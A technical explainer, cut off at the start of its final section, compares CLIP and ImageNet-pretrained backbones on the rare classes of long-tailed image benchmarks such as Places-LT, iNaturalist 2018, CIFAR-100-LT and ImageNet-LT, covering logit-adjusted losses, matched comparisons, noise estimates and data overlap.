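# Why CLIP may do better than ImageNet-pretrained backbones on rare classes in long-tailed training

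## Long-tailed training and the two kinds of pretrained model

Long-tailed recognition means training an image classifier to do well on every class when a few classes have hundreds or thousands of training images and most have far fewer, sometimes only two or five. Many researchers now start from a backbone, a network already trained on another large collection to turn an image into a feature vector (a list of numbers describing the image). They add a classifier and fit the result to the long-tailed data, which they call the downstream task. One kind of backbone is trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people sorted into labelled classes. The other is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021 after training it on web images and their accompanying text. Fine-tuned CLIP models often score higher on the rare classes than models with ImageNet backbones, by several points on some benchmarks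 but not at all on others. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this advantage.

### The long tail and how researchers score it

Sort the $K$ classes of a training set by size, so that $n_1 \ge n_2 \ge \dots \ge n_K$. Yuan (2026), in *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification*, follows the usual convention and calls the set long-tailed when these counts fall off rapidly and a small number of classes holds most of the images. That is a loose definition, since nobody says how rapid is rapid. The number that people report is the imbalance ratio,

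$$\rho = \frac{n_1}{n_K},$$

the size of the largest class over the size of the smallest. It looks at only two classes, and Van Horn, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2017), in *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset*, warned that outliers can distort it. Still, it separates datasets well enough. In their comparison ImageNet-1K, the standard ImageNet with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, has a ratio of 1.78. Their own collection of species photographs has a ratio of 435.

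Imbalance harms training because networks learn from small random batches of images, which often contain no examples of a rare class. Yuan calculates the effect for a training set of 10,847 images, with 500 in the largest class and 5 in the smallest. A batch of 128 contains on average 5.9 images of the largest class and 0.059 of the smallest, so the smallest class is missing from roughly 94% of batches. In those batches it is only ever a wrong answer, and each update slightly lowers its score. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, cite this suppression as the motive for one family of earlier remedies.

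In *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* (2019), Liu, Miao and colleagues sorted classes into three groups that later work has largely kept. Many-shot classes have more than 100 training images, medium-shot classes have 20 to 100, and few-shot classes have fewer than 20. Other papers call these groups head, medium and tail. Liu and colleagues also built two of the standard benchmarks, ImageNet-LT and Places-LT. *Long-Tailed Recognition Using Class-Balanced Experts* (2020) counts 391 many-shot, 473 medium-shot and 136 few-shot classes in ImageNet-LT. The 136 few-shot classes share 1,643 images, about 12 each, or 1.4% of the training set. In Places-LT, 71 of the 365 classes are few-shot, and they share 804 of the 62,500 images.

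With proportions like these, ordinary accuracy is close to useless as a measure of rare-class performance. Suppose the ImageNet-LT test images came in the same proportions as the training images. A model that got every few-shot image wrong would lose 1.4 points. So researchers test on a balanced set, which in ImageNet-LT has 50 images of every class, and there the same model loses 13.6 points. Menon and colleagues write the quantity at stake as the balanced error, the plain average of the error rates of the $L$ classes:

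$$\mathrm{BER}(f) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{y=1}^{L} P\big(f \text{ predicts a class other than } y \,\big|\, \text{the true class is } y\big).$$

Even on a balanced test set, overall accuracy can change little when accuracy on rare classes changes a lot, because it weights each group by its number of classes. On ImageNet-LT, a gain of ten points on the few-shot classes raises overall accuracy by only 1.4 points. A comparison of CLIP and ImageNet backbones therefore has to report accuracy for each group separately.

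### Four benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from four datasets. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) gives the sizes below for the first three, and Yuan gives the size of CIFAR-100-LT at its most imbalanced common setting.

| Benchmark | Training images | Classes | Largest / smallest class | Imbalance ratio | Source of the tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
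| ImageNet-LT | 115.8K | 1,000 | 1,280 / 5 | 256 | Subsampling |
| Places-LT | 62.5K | 365 | 4,980 / 5 | 996 | Subsampling |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 437.5K | 8,142 | 1,000 / 2 | 500 | Natural |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 10.8K | 100 | 500 / 5 | 100 (also 50 and 10) | Subsampling |

The figure to use for the Places-LT training split is 62,500 images, from *To Balance or Not to Balance* (2019), which also lists 7,300 images for validation and 36,500 for testing, or 106,300 in all. Liu and colleagues put the dataset at 184.5K images, and *A Simple Long-Tailed Recognition Baseline via Vision-Language Model* (2021), one of the first attempts to use CLIP on these benchmarks, repeats that number for the training split. But 184.5K is larger than even the three splits combined.

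Three of the four tails are artificial. Liu and colleagues made ImageNet-LT and Places-LT by throwing away images from ImageNet-1K and from Places-2, a large collection of scene photographs, until the class sizes followed a Pareto distribution (a power law, here with power value 6). CIFAR-100-LT starts from CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, were among those who cut it down artificially to a chosen degree of imbalance. The usual recipe is exponential decay,

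$$n_k = n_1\,\rho^{-(k-1)/(K-1)},$$

so that at a ratio of 100 each class is about 4.5% smaller than the one before it. This works out at 35 many-shot, 35 medium-shot and 30 few-shot classes.

iNaturalist 2018 is naturally long-tailed. Its images come from a website where amateur naturalists post photographs of plants, animals and fungi, and some species are more abundant and easier to photograph than others, as Song and Belongie (2018) note in *Introducing the iNaturalist 2018 Challenge*. The raw data has a longer tail than any benchmark. When Van Horn and colleagues assembled the 2017 edition, more than 19,000 of the archive's roughly 54,000 classes had a single observation, and they kept only classes with at least 20 observations from 20 different people. *Feature Space Augmentation for Long-Tailed Data* (2020) notes that iNaturalist 2018 has three validation images for each species, so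 accuracy on any one species can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%, and only averages over many species are informative.

The long tail in ImageNet-LT is artificial rather than natural. Its classes became rare because images were removed from ImageNet-1K, not because of anything about the objects pictured. ImageNet-1K averages 1,281 images per class, and its largest class is 1.78 times the size of its smallest, so even the smallest must have about 700. A class with five images in ImageNet-LT has therefore lost over 99% of its original images.

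### Pretraining on labels

A standard ImageNet backbone learns by supervised classification. The network turns an image $x$ into a feature vector $\phi(x)$, and a linear classifier gives every class $k$ a score, or logit,

$$z_k = w_k \cdot \phi(x) + b_k .$$

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. Training adjusts the feature extractor and the classifier together. Afterwards, the researcher keeps the feature extractor and replaces the classifier with a new one for the downstream classes. ImageNet-1K backbones learn to distinguish 1,000 classes, while ImageNet-21K backbones learn from a larger version of the dataset with about 21,000. In both cases, the list of classes is fixed in advance, and training identifies each class only by its position in the list, not by its name.

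An ImageNet-1K backbone has already trained on the images that Liu and colleagues removed to create the tail of ImageNet-LT, so using one on that benchmark would defeat the benchmark's purpose. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a network from scratch on ImageNet-LT and used ImageNet pretraining only for Places-LT. In *LIFT+*, the follow-up to the 2024 paper, Shi, Wei and Li (2025) left backbones pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K out of their ImageNet-LT results because the classes overlap, and warned that the same problem makes scores on CIFAR-100-LT exceptionally high. Places-LT and iNaturalist 2018 are better for comparing the two kinds of backbone because they overlap less with ImageNet, though some overlap remains, since ImageNet-1K alone includes about 60 species of birds.

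### Pretraining on captions

CLIP has no list of classes. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from public sources on the internet. They drew up 500,000 search queries and looked for pairs whose text contained one of them. The queries included every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, word pairs that tend to occur together, the titles of Wikipedia articles above a certain search volume, and any remaining entries of WordNet, a lexical database. ImageNet also takes its classes from WordNet, so the search covered the ImageNet vocabulary by design.

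OpenAI included up to 20,000 image-text pairs per query in CLIP's training data, which it describes as approximate class balancing. The cap limits the number of pairs for the most common concepts, but it cannot add pictures of things that are rare on the web. The average was 800 pairs per query, which suggests that most queries were far below the cap.

The model consists of two encoders, both trained from scratch. One turns images into vectors and is either a ResNet (a convolutional network) or a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. The other is a transformer that does the same for text. A linear projection after each encoder brings the vectors into one shared space, where CLIP scales them to length one. Take a batch of $N$ pairs, with image vectors $u_1,\dots,u_N$ and text vectors $v_1,\dots,v_N$. Training computes all $N \times N$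 similarities

$$s_{ij} = e^{t}\, u_i \cdot v_j ,$$

where $t$ is a learned number that sets how sharply the model distinguishes close matches from near misses. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}} \;-\; \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}}}\right].$$

The first term measures how well the model identifies the right text given the image, and the second how well it identifies the right image given the text. Minimizing both pulls matching pairs together and pushes mismatched ones apart. The batches were very large, at $N = 32{,}768$. Radford and colleagues point out that each step amounts to a classification problem with 32,768 classes, each with one example and a description in place of a label.

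This gives CLIP an ability that an ImageNet backbone lacks. To classify an image without any further training, one writes a prompt for each candidate class, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the class whose prompt lies closest to the image. With image feature $f_I$ and prompt features $f_{T_1},\dots,f_{T_K}$, the zero-shot rule is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{k}\; \frac{f_I \cdot f_{T_k}}{\lVert f_I\rVert\,\lVert f_{T_k}\rVert},$$

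that is, the largest cosine similarity. The wording of the prompt makes some difference. A bare class name can be ambiguous (ImageNet contains both the crane that lifts and the crane that flies), and Radford and colleagues gained almost five points on ImageNet by putting names into sentences and averaging over 80 such templates. Their best model reached 76.2% on ImageNet without using any of its labelled training images.

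Zero-shot CLIP does not use the downstream training set. This matters for long-tailed work because whether a class has 1,280 training images or five cannot affect the model's predictions. Zero-shot CLIP is also a linear classifier whose weights are the prompt features, so it can serve as the starting point for further training.

### Fine-tuning, and correcting for class frequency

Someone who wants to do better than zero-shot has to train on the long-tailed data and decide how much of the model to change.

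Full fine-tuning updates every weight of the backbone, about 86 million for ViT-B/16, the vision transformer with 16-pixel patches that most of the CLIP results here use. Classifier-only fine-tuning freezes the backbone and trains only the new classifier, which has 768 weights per class, or 768,000 for ImageNet-LT. Lightweight fine-tuning trains the classifier and a small number of weights inside the backbone, and it has several versions. Adapters are small networks added inside each transformer block. LoRA adds a compact correction to existing weight matrices, and BitFit trains only the bias terms. The crudest version in *LIFT+* trains only an arbitrary small share of the entries in each weight matrix, as little as 0.1%. In their main ImageNet-LT experiment, Shi and colleagues trained 0.62 million backbone parameters, under 1% of the total.

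Whichever they choose, most of them also change the loss, because a model trained on imbalanced data learns the imbalance. By Bayes' rule the probability of a class given an image is proportional to the frequency of the class times the probability of such an image within the class, $P(y \mid x) \propto P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$. On a balanced test set the first factor is the same for every class and ought to drop out. Menon and colleagues therefore divide by it, which in terms of logits means subtracting a logarithm. Let $\pi_y$ be the share of class $y$ in the training set. One can train as usual and then predict the class with the largest $z_y - \log \pi_y$. Or one can build the correction into training with the logit-adjusted loss:

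$$\mathcal{L}(x,y) = -\log \frac{\exp(z_y + \log \pi_y)}{\sum_{k}\exp(z_k + \log \pi_k)} .$$

The loss adds the term that the other method subtracts, but both reduce the bias toward frequent classes. During training, the added term raises the scores of frequent classes, so the model does not have to learn higher raw scores $z_k$ for them just because they are frequent. At test time the researcher drops the term and uses $z_k$ alone.

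Take two classes with 1,000 and 10 training images. Their shares are 0.990 and 0.0099, and the logarithms of those shares are about −0.01 and −4.62, a difference of $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. Suppose the model gives both classes the same raw score. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the loss on an image of either class is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Under the adjusted loss, it is 0.01 for an image of the frequent class and 4.6 for an image of the rare class, so nearly all the training signal per image goes toward raising the rare class's score on its own images. To reduce the loss on a rare image to 0.69, the model has to score the rare class 4.6 above the frequent one.

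If a conventionally trained model gives the frequent class a logit 3 higher than the rare class's, its prediction makes the frequent class about 20 times as probable. The frequent class started with odds of 100 to 1 because it has 100 times as many training examples. The image lowered those odds to 20 to 1, so it favors the rare class by a factor of 5. Applying the correction after training subtracts log 100, about 4.6, from the frequent class's lead, which puts the rare class ahead by 1.6.

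Menon and colleagues argue that multiplying the loss on rare images by a large weight has little effect once a network fits all its training images, because a solution with no training error stays optimal under any weighting. The logit adjustment instead requires a wider margin on rare images, and they prove that its ideal solution minimises the balanced error.

Shi and colleagues trained the same CLIP backbone on ImageNet-LT with two different losses. Few-shot accuracy was 43.3% with plain cross-entropy and 73.4% with the logit-adjusted loss, while many-shot accuracy fell from 86.0% to 81.0%. Both runs averaged predictions over several crops of each test image. The 30-point gain is far larger than most choices of backbone could produce, so we can learn little about pretraining by comparing CLIP with an ImageNet model unless both were trained with the same correction.

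The adjustment assumes that the ten training images of a rare class look like the test images of that class, and it cannot help a model that has not learned what the class looks like. It also accounts only for how often each class appears in the downstream training set.

### Two meanings of "rare"

A class can be rare in the downstream training set, which is what "few-shot" refers to, or in the pretraining data. For CLIP, rarity in pretraining depends on how many of its 400 million image-text pairs show or mention the class. There is little reason to expect the two counts to agree when the long tail is artificial. An everyday object can have five images in ImageNet-LT and a great many on the web.

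Zero-shot CLIP is not trained on the long-tailed dataset, so only rarity in its pretraining data can hurt its accuracy. With ViT-L/14, a larger CLIP model, *LIFT+* reports zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet-LT of 74.6% for the many-shot classes and 72.3% for the few-shot classes. On Places-LT, accuracy is higher for the few-shot classes, at 45.1% compared with 38.1% for the many-shot classes. The classes that Liu and colleagues made rare are evidently not, as a group, much harder for a model that was not trained on their selection of images.

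On iNaturalist 2018, the same model reaches only 5.8% accuracy overall, with 11.1% on many-shot species and 4.9% on few-shot ones. The overall figure may be low partly because similar species are hard to tell apart and their scientific names are unfamiliar. The gap between the groups is more suggestive, since the model chooses from the same 8,142 species in both cases. Species that amateur naturalists seldom photograph probably also seldom appear on the web with a caption, so species that are rare in iNaturalist may well be rare in CLIP's pretraining data too. Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP beat a classifier trained on ImageNet features by more than 20 points on cars and food but lost by more than 10 on flowers and aircraft. They suspected that these differences came mainly from how well each pretraining set covered each subject, though they did not count the examples.

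## How large the gap is, by class group

Measuring CLIP's advantage fairly means fine-tuning two backbones of the same design, one pretrained with CLIP and one on ImageNet, on the same long-tailed data in the same way. Few published tables include this comparison. Most compare a CLIP vision transformer with older convolutional networks, or with networks that had no pretraining.

*LIFT+* (Shi et al.) comes closest to a matched comparison. It trains a small adapter in every transformer block and a new classifier on each of two ViT-B/16 backbones, one from CLIP and one from ImageNet-21K. Both runs use the logit-adjusted loss, the same learning rate and the same number of passes over the data (5, or 15 on iNaturalist 2018). However, CLIP learned from different images as well as from captions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of captions versus labels. The classifiers also started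 differently, from text features for CLIP and from class averages for ImageNet-21K, which has no text encoder.

The tables below mark these pairs as matched. All scores are percentages on balanced test sets, without test-time ensembling (averaging predictions over several crops of an image). They come from *LIFT+* unless otherwise noted.

### Places-LT

Besides the matched pair, the table lists LPT, which adapts a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K by adding learned vectors to its input, and BALLAD, the CLIP method from *A Simple Long-Tailed Recognition Baseline via Vision-Language Model*. In the table, the long-tailed training methods PaCo, MiSLAS and LiVT start from ImageNet-1K weights.

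| Method | Pretraining | Network | All | Many | Medium | Few | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIFT+ | CLIP | ViT-B/16 | 51.5 | 50.8 | 52.0 | 51.6 | Yes |
| LIFT+ | ImageNet-21K | ViT-B/16 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 48.7 | 46.3 | Yes |
| LPT | ImageNet-21K | ViT-B/16 | 50.1 | 49.3 | 52.3 | 46.9 | No |
| BALLAD | CLIP | ViT-B/16 | 49.5 | 49.3 | 50.2 | 48.4 | No |
| LIFT+ (bias terms only) | CLIP | ResNet-50 | 46.6 | 47.3 | 47.9 | 42.2 | No |
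| PaCo | ImageNet-1K | ResNet-152 | 41.2 | 36.1 | 47.9 | 35.3 | No |
| LiVT | ImageNet-1K | ViT-B/16 | 40.8 | 48.1 | 40.6 | 27.5 | No |
| MiSLAS | ImageNet-1K | ResNet-152 | 40.4 | 39.6 | 43.3 | 36.1 | No |

In the matched pair, CLIP leads by 2.4 points on the many-shot classes, 3.3 on the medium-shot and 5.3 on the few-shot. The lead on rare classes is about twice the lead on frequent ones, though part of it comes from CLIP's better starting classifier.

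The ImageNet-21K backbone can probably do better than 48.1%. Shi and colleagues report their tuning experiments for CLIP, and LPT gets 50.1% from ImageNet-21K weights with a much longer schedule of 80 passes over the data. Against LPT, CLIP's overall lead shrinks to 1.4 points and its medium-shot lead disappears. Its few-shot lead hardly changes, at 4.7 points, which makes it more reliable than the medium-shot lead.

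But CLIP weights do not guarantee an advantage on few-shot classes. BALLAD leads LPT by only 1.5 points on these classes, and another CLIP method in the same comparison, which adds text from the web, reaches only 42.0%. A CLIP model's few-shot accuracy can vary by almost ten points depending on the method, roughly twice the gap between the matched backbones.

### How much of the gap comes from the network

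The few-shot gap between CLIP ViT-B/16 and MiSLAS on Places-LT is 15.5 points, three times the gap in the matched comparison. But the two models also use different networks, a vision transformer and a ResNet-152.

The CLIP ResNet-50 in the table helps separate the effect of the network from the effect of pretraining. With CLIP pretraining in both cases, replacing ViT-B/16 with ResNet-50 lowers few-shot accuracy from 51.6% to 42.2%, which accounts for 9.4 of the 15.5 points. Shi and colleagues had no adapter designed for ResNets, so they trained the bias terms instead. The same substitution on ViT-B/16 lowers accuracy by only about one point, so the network explains most of the drop. The other 6.1 points cannot come from CLIP having a bigger or newer network, because ResNet-50 has a third as many layers as ResNet-152.

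The CLIP ResNet-50 also beats both ResNet-152 methods overall, by 5.4 points over PaCo and 6.2 over MiSLAS. Oddly, its largest lead over PaCo, 11.2 points, is on many-shot classes, where PaCo loses a good deal of accuracy. The two tie on medium-shot classes at 47.9%. Because the training methods also differ, none of these leads isolates the effect of CLIP pretraining.

Another comparison keeps the training method fixed and changes the network. cRT trains the whole network on the imbalanced data, then retrains only the classifier with the classes balanced. On Places-LT, cRT with an ImageNet-1K ResNet-152 scores 42.0% on many-shot classes, 37.6% on medium-shot and 24.9% on few-shot. *LT-Soups* (Aminbeidokhti, Roy and colleagues, 2025) lists 51.0%, 43.1% and 35.4% for cRT with CLIP ViT-B/16. CLIP is ahead by 9.0 points on many-shot classes, 5.5 on medium-shot and 10.5 on few-shot, so here it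 helps frequent classes almost as much as rare ones.

The effect of the network alone depends on the dataset and the method. *Confusion-Aware Spectral Regularizer for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports results for several networks trained with one method on ImageNet-LT. Overall accuracy was 50.3% with a ResNet, 63.8% with a base-size vision transformer and 69.3% with a large one. Yet LiVT, which uses the same ViT-B/16 design as CLIP, has the lowest few-shot score in the Places-LT table. Using a transformer can therefore inflate CLIP's apparent advantage by ten points or more, but it does not produce good few-shot accuracy on its own.

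### iNaturalist 2018: a small reversal

On iNaturalist 2018, the ImageNet-21K backbone does better than CLIP in the matched comparison. The table also includes RAC, which looks up similar examples in an external collection as it classifies. LiVT is not pretrained on outside data for this benchmark.

| Method | Pretraining | Network | All | Many | Medium | Few | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
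| LIFT+ | CLIP | ViT-B/16 | 79.2 | 73.0 | 79.1 | 80.8 | Yes |
| LIFT+ | ImageNet-21K | ViT-B/16 | 81.1 | 74.5 | 81.5 | 82.4 | Yes |
| RAC | ImageNet-21K | ViT-B/16 | 80.2 | 75.9 | 80.5 | 81.1 | No |
| LPT | ImageNet-21K | ViT-B/16 | 76.1 | – | – | 79.3 | No |
| LiVT | None | ViT-B/16 | 76.1 | 78.9 | 76.5 | 74.8 | No |
| LIFT+ | CLIP | ViT-L/14 | 84.0 | 79.1 | 83.9 | 85.4 | No |

ImageNet-21K leads by 1.5 points on the many-shot species, 2.4 on the medium-shot and 1.6 on the few-shot. This lead does not grow as the classes get rarer, unlike CLIP's lead on Places-LT.

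These differences are small enough that comparing a score with test-time ensembling to one without it can reverse a ranking. CLIP scores 79.2% without ensembling, below RAC's 80.2%, but with ensembling it reaches 80.5% and appears to be ahead. The ImageNet-21K model also improves with ensembling, to 82.1%, so it still leads CLIP when both use it.

CLIP scores 6.0 points higher than LiVT on few-shot species and 5.9 points lower on many-shot ones. In *SciLT*, Chen and Su (2026) noticed this many-shot drop across fine-tuned models and attributed it to the dataset's fine-grained classes, which are unlike the everyday objects and scenes in the other benchmarks. The loss function is a more likely cause. When Shi and colleagues trained their CLIP model with plain cross-entropy, it scored 82.8% on many-shot species and 71.2% on few-shot ones, both with ensembling. With the logit-adjusted loss, it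 scored 74.4% and 82.3%. CLIP features can evidently separate the common species well, but the adjustment lowers accuracy on them while raising it on the rare ones.

Chen and Su also express the gains from fine-tuning as percentages of the best conventional score. The 2024 version of LIFT improves on that score by 26% on ImageNet-LT, 25% on Places-LT and 4% on iNaturalist 2018. They describe all the conventional models as trained from scratch, but the ones on Places-LT started from ImageNet-1K weights. The 25% is therefore a gain over models pretrained on ImageNet, though those models also differ from LIFT in network and method. The other two percentages are gains over models with no outside pretraining.

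The larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, beats the ImageNet-21K ViT-B/16 by 2.9 points overall. *LIFT+* includes no ImageNet-21K model of the same size, so this result isn't evidence for CLIP pretraining. Going up one model size adds 4.8 points on this benchmark, more than twice the difference between the two kinds of pretraining.

### CIFAR-100-LT: a large reversal, with overlapping classes

On CIFAR-100-LT the ImageNet-21K backbone is far ahead at every imbalance ratio. Shi and colleagues give only overall accuracy here.

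| Method | Pretraining | Network | Ratio 100 | Ratio 50 | Ratio 10 | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIFT+ | CLIP | ViT-B/16 | 81.7 | 83.1 | 84.7 | Yes |
| LIFT+ | ImageNet-21K | ViT-B/16 | 89.3 | 90.1 | 91.6 | Yes |
| LPT | ImageNet-21K | ViT-B/16 | 89.1 | 90.0 | 91.0 | No |
| BALLAD | CLIP | ViT-B/16 | 77.8 | – | – | No |
| PaCo | None | ResNet-32 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 64.2 | No |

Does CLIP trail on the rare classes too? Aminbeidokhti and colleagues trained CLIP ViT-B/16 with a similar lightweight method at ratio 100. They report 85.2% on the many-shot classes, 80.9% on the medium-shot and 77.1% on the few-shot, or 81.3% overall. There is no such breakdown for the ImageNet-21K model, but its overall score limits what the breakdown could be. Thirty of the 100 classes are few-shot. For the ImageNet-21K model to score below 77.1% on those, it would have to average more than

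$$\frac{89.3 - 0.30 \times 77.1}{0.70} \approx 94.5\%$$

on the other 70. That seems unlikely, since the same backbone averages 91.6% at ratio 10, where every class has at least 50 training images. CLIP is therefore probably behind on the few-shot classes as well.

The usual objection to this result is that ImageNet-21K and CIFAR-100 have overlapping classes, which Shi and colleagues had already flagged as possible data leakage in the 2024 LIFT paper. The overlap matters even if the datasets share no images, as long as the backbone learned to tell a class from others during pretraining.

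That is a good reason not to use CIFAR-100-LT to test how a backbone handles unfamiliar rare classes. But the same objection applies to CLIP's results on ImageNet-LT, since CLIP's web data probably included many pictures of those classes. It would be inconsistent to count prior exposure as leakage for ImageNet-21K but as good pretraining for CLIP.

### ImageNet-LT: no fair ImageNet baseline

ImageNet-LT has the most lopsided numbers but is the least useful benchmark for comparing CLIP with ImageNet pretraining, because an ImageNet-1K backbone was already trained on the images removed to create the tail. The benchmark also keeps the original ImageNet test split, so someone could skip the long-tailed training and report an ordinary ImageNet-1K classifier's usual accuracy as an ImageNet-LT score.

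The usual baselines for CLIP here are therefore models trained from scratch. RIDE, in the last row, combines several classifiers that specialise in different parts of the data.

| Method | Pretraining | Network | All | Many | Medium | Few | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIFT+ | CLIP | ViT-B/16 | 77.0 | 79.9 | 76.1 | 71.7 | No |
| BALLAD | CLIP | ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 69.8 | No |
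| LIFT+ (bias terms only) | CLIP | ResNet-50 | 65.9 | 70.1 | 65.1 | 57.2 | No |
| LiVT | None | ViT-B/16 | 60.9 | 73.6 | 56.4 | 41.0 | No |
| RIDE | None | ResNet-50 | 55.4 | 66.2 | 52.3 | 36.5 | No |

When both models use ViT-B/16, CLIP leads LiVT by 6.3 points on the many-shot classes, 19.7 on the medium-shot and 30.7 on the few-shot. (The 2024 version of LIFT scored almost the same on the few-shot classes, at 71.5%.) When both use ResNet-50, CLIP leads RIDE by 3.9, 12.8 and 20.7 points. Because the gap appears with both networks, network design cannot explain it. But in each pair, one model had large-scale pretraining and the other was trained only on the benchmark, so the gap measures the value of pretraining in general.

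Pretraining without CLIP can produce gains of a similar size. Zhu and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100-LT from scratch and from pretrained weights. OpenAI released no CLIP model of that size, so the weights are almost certainly not CLIP's. With their best method, pretraining raised few-shot accuracy from 37.4% to 63.3%, a gain of 26 points. CIFAR-100 may overlap with the pretraining data, but the result is enough reason not to credit captions for the 30 points on ImageNet-LT.

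### Chest X-rays and other medical images

All four benchmarks consist of ordinary photographs. *Long-Tailed Classification of Thorax Diseases on Chest X-Ray* (2022) introduced long-tailed benchmarks made of X-rays, and compared training methods on an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 with everything else held fixed. One of them, NIH-CXR-LT, has 20 classes, with 53,260 images in the largest and 12 in the smallest. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues later set their CLIP results beside these scores:

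| Method | Pretraining | Network | All | Many | Medium | Few |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIFT | CLIP | ViT-B/16 | 38.5 | 43.3 | 40.4 | 25.5 |
| cRT | CLIP | ViT-B/16 | 37.7 | 42.9 | 39.3 | 25.0 |
| LT-Soups | CLIP | ViT-B/16 | 39.3 | 42.4 | 40.7 | 30.8 |
| cRT | ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50 | 38.0 | 43.3 | 37.4 | 30.0 |

CLIP's advantage disappears on these X-rays. With cRT on both backbones, the overall scores are nearly equal, but CLIP is 5.0 points behind on the rarest classes, even though its network is larger and newer. Only LT-Soups, which averages the weights of several fine-tuned CLIP models, closes that gap. The few-shot figures are uncertain, because the published averages fit a split of seven, nine and four classes, so these figures seem to rest on only four diseases. It is safer to say that CLIP has no visible advantage here than that it does worse.

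Chen and Su found something similar with their own split of the same X-ray collection. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 with adapters and trained a small ResNet-18 from scratch, using the logit-adjusted loss for both. On the X-rays, accuracy averaged over classes was 20.8% for CLIP and 24.6% for the ResNet. CLIP was more accurate on photographs of skin lesions (72.4% against 65.9%) and images of blood cells (98.2% against 95.8%), so it does not do worse on all medical images. X-rays may be further from anything in its pretraining data than skin lesions are.

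### How far to trust the differences

The tables in *LIFT+* have no error bars. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues report using a single random seed, except for the averaged models, which need several. Chen and Su leave runs with multiple seeds to future work. Readers therefore have to estimate the noise from other evidence.

The finite size of the test sets is one source of noise, and it is easy to calculate. If a model has accuracy $p$ on $n$ test images, and the images count as independent draws, the standard error is

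$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

The 71 few-shot classes of Places-LT have 100 test images each, 7,100 in total. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 0.6 points for one model and about 0.8 points for the difference between two. CLIP's few-shot lead of 5.3 points is over six times the latter. iNaturalist 2018 has about 24,400 validation images, so the standard error of the overall difference is under 0.4 points, and the ImageNet-21K lead of 1.9 points is about five times that. A different sample of test images would probably not reverse either result.

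Training is the larger source of uncertainty, since another seed or a slightly different set-up would give a different model. Lightweight CLIP models on CIFAR-100-LT at imbalance ratio 100 score 80.3% in the 2024 LIFT paper, 81.3% in *LT-Soups* and 81.7% in *LIFT+*. On the few-shot classes of Places-LT, CLIP scores 50.5% with LIFT and 51.6% with *LIFT+*. These pipelines also differ in augmentation and training length, so the spread of 1 to 1.5 points is only a rough guide to how much chance affects the results. By that guide, CLIP's few-shot lead on Places-LT and its deficit on CIFAR-100-LT are too large to be explained by training variation. The CIFAR deficit also appears in both LIFT papers, at 8.8 and 7.6 points. The 1.6-point few-shot deficit on iNaturalist 2018 could be partly due to chance or tuning.

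Results for full fine-tuning vary much more between research groups. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues report 63.9% accuracy on the few-shot classes of ImageNet-LT for a fully fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 with the logit-adjusted loss. Shi and colleagues report 51.9% for nominally the same approach, even with test-time ensembling. This 12-point gap for one backbone is larger than the gap between two backbones in any matched comparison, so scores from separate papers are a poor basis for comparing fully fine-tuned models.

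More recent work has raised the scores but has not repeated the matched comparison. *Semantic-guided Fine-tuning of Foundation Model for Long-tailed Visual Recognition* (2025) reports 53.8% on the few-shot classes of Places-LT, 2.9 points above its closest competitor. That competitor's 50.9% equals the 2024 LIFT score with ensembling, so the ensembled 51.7% in *LIFT+* is probably the fair reference point. *CUE* (2026) uses CLIP ViT-B/16 by default and reports comparisons with other methods it labels CLIP-based. Chen and Su compare CLIP with training from scratch, and Zhu and colleagues compare training methods on a backbone other than CLIP.

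Zhu and colleagues report the highest few-shot accuracy on iNaturalist 2018 of any model near this size, 85.4% with a pretrained network smaller than ViT-B/16, but their figures are inconsistent. Their overall accuracy, 85.44%, is higher than the accuracy they give for each of the three class groups (76.32%, 82.08% and 85.40%). An average over all classes cannot exceed every group's average, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong or come from a different calculation. If the few-shot figure is correct, it would suggest that a non-CLIP backbone can beat CLIP on those classes by more than the matched pair indicates.

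Some papers also mislabel backbones. *CUE* lists LPT and RAC among its CLIP-based competitors, and Aminbeidokhti and colleagues list LPT under fine-tuned CLIP, but Shi and colleagues identify LPT and RAC as ImageNet-21K methods. A reader who accepted the CLIP labels would credit CLIP with the best ImageNet-21K result on Places-LT in the table above, and would find almost no strong ImageNet-21K competitor left.

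## The case that CLIP had already seen the rare classes

The simplest explanation for CLIP's accuracy on few-shot classes is that those classes were not rare in its pretraining data. A class with five training images in ImageNet-LT may have appeared in thousands of CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs. In that case, CLIP had already learned the class before fine-tuning, and its accuracy is weak evidence of how well it learns from few examples.

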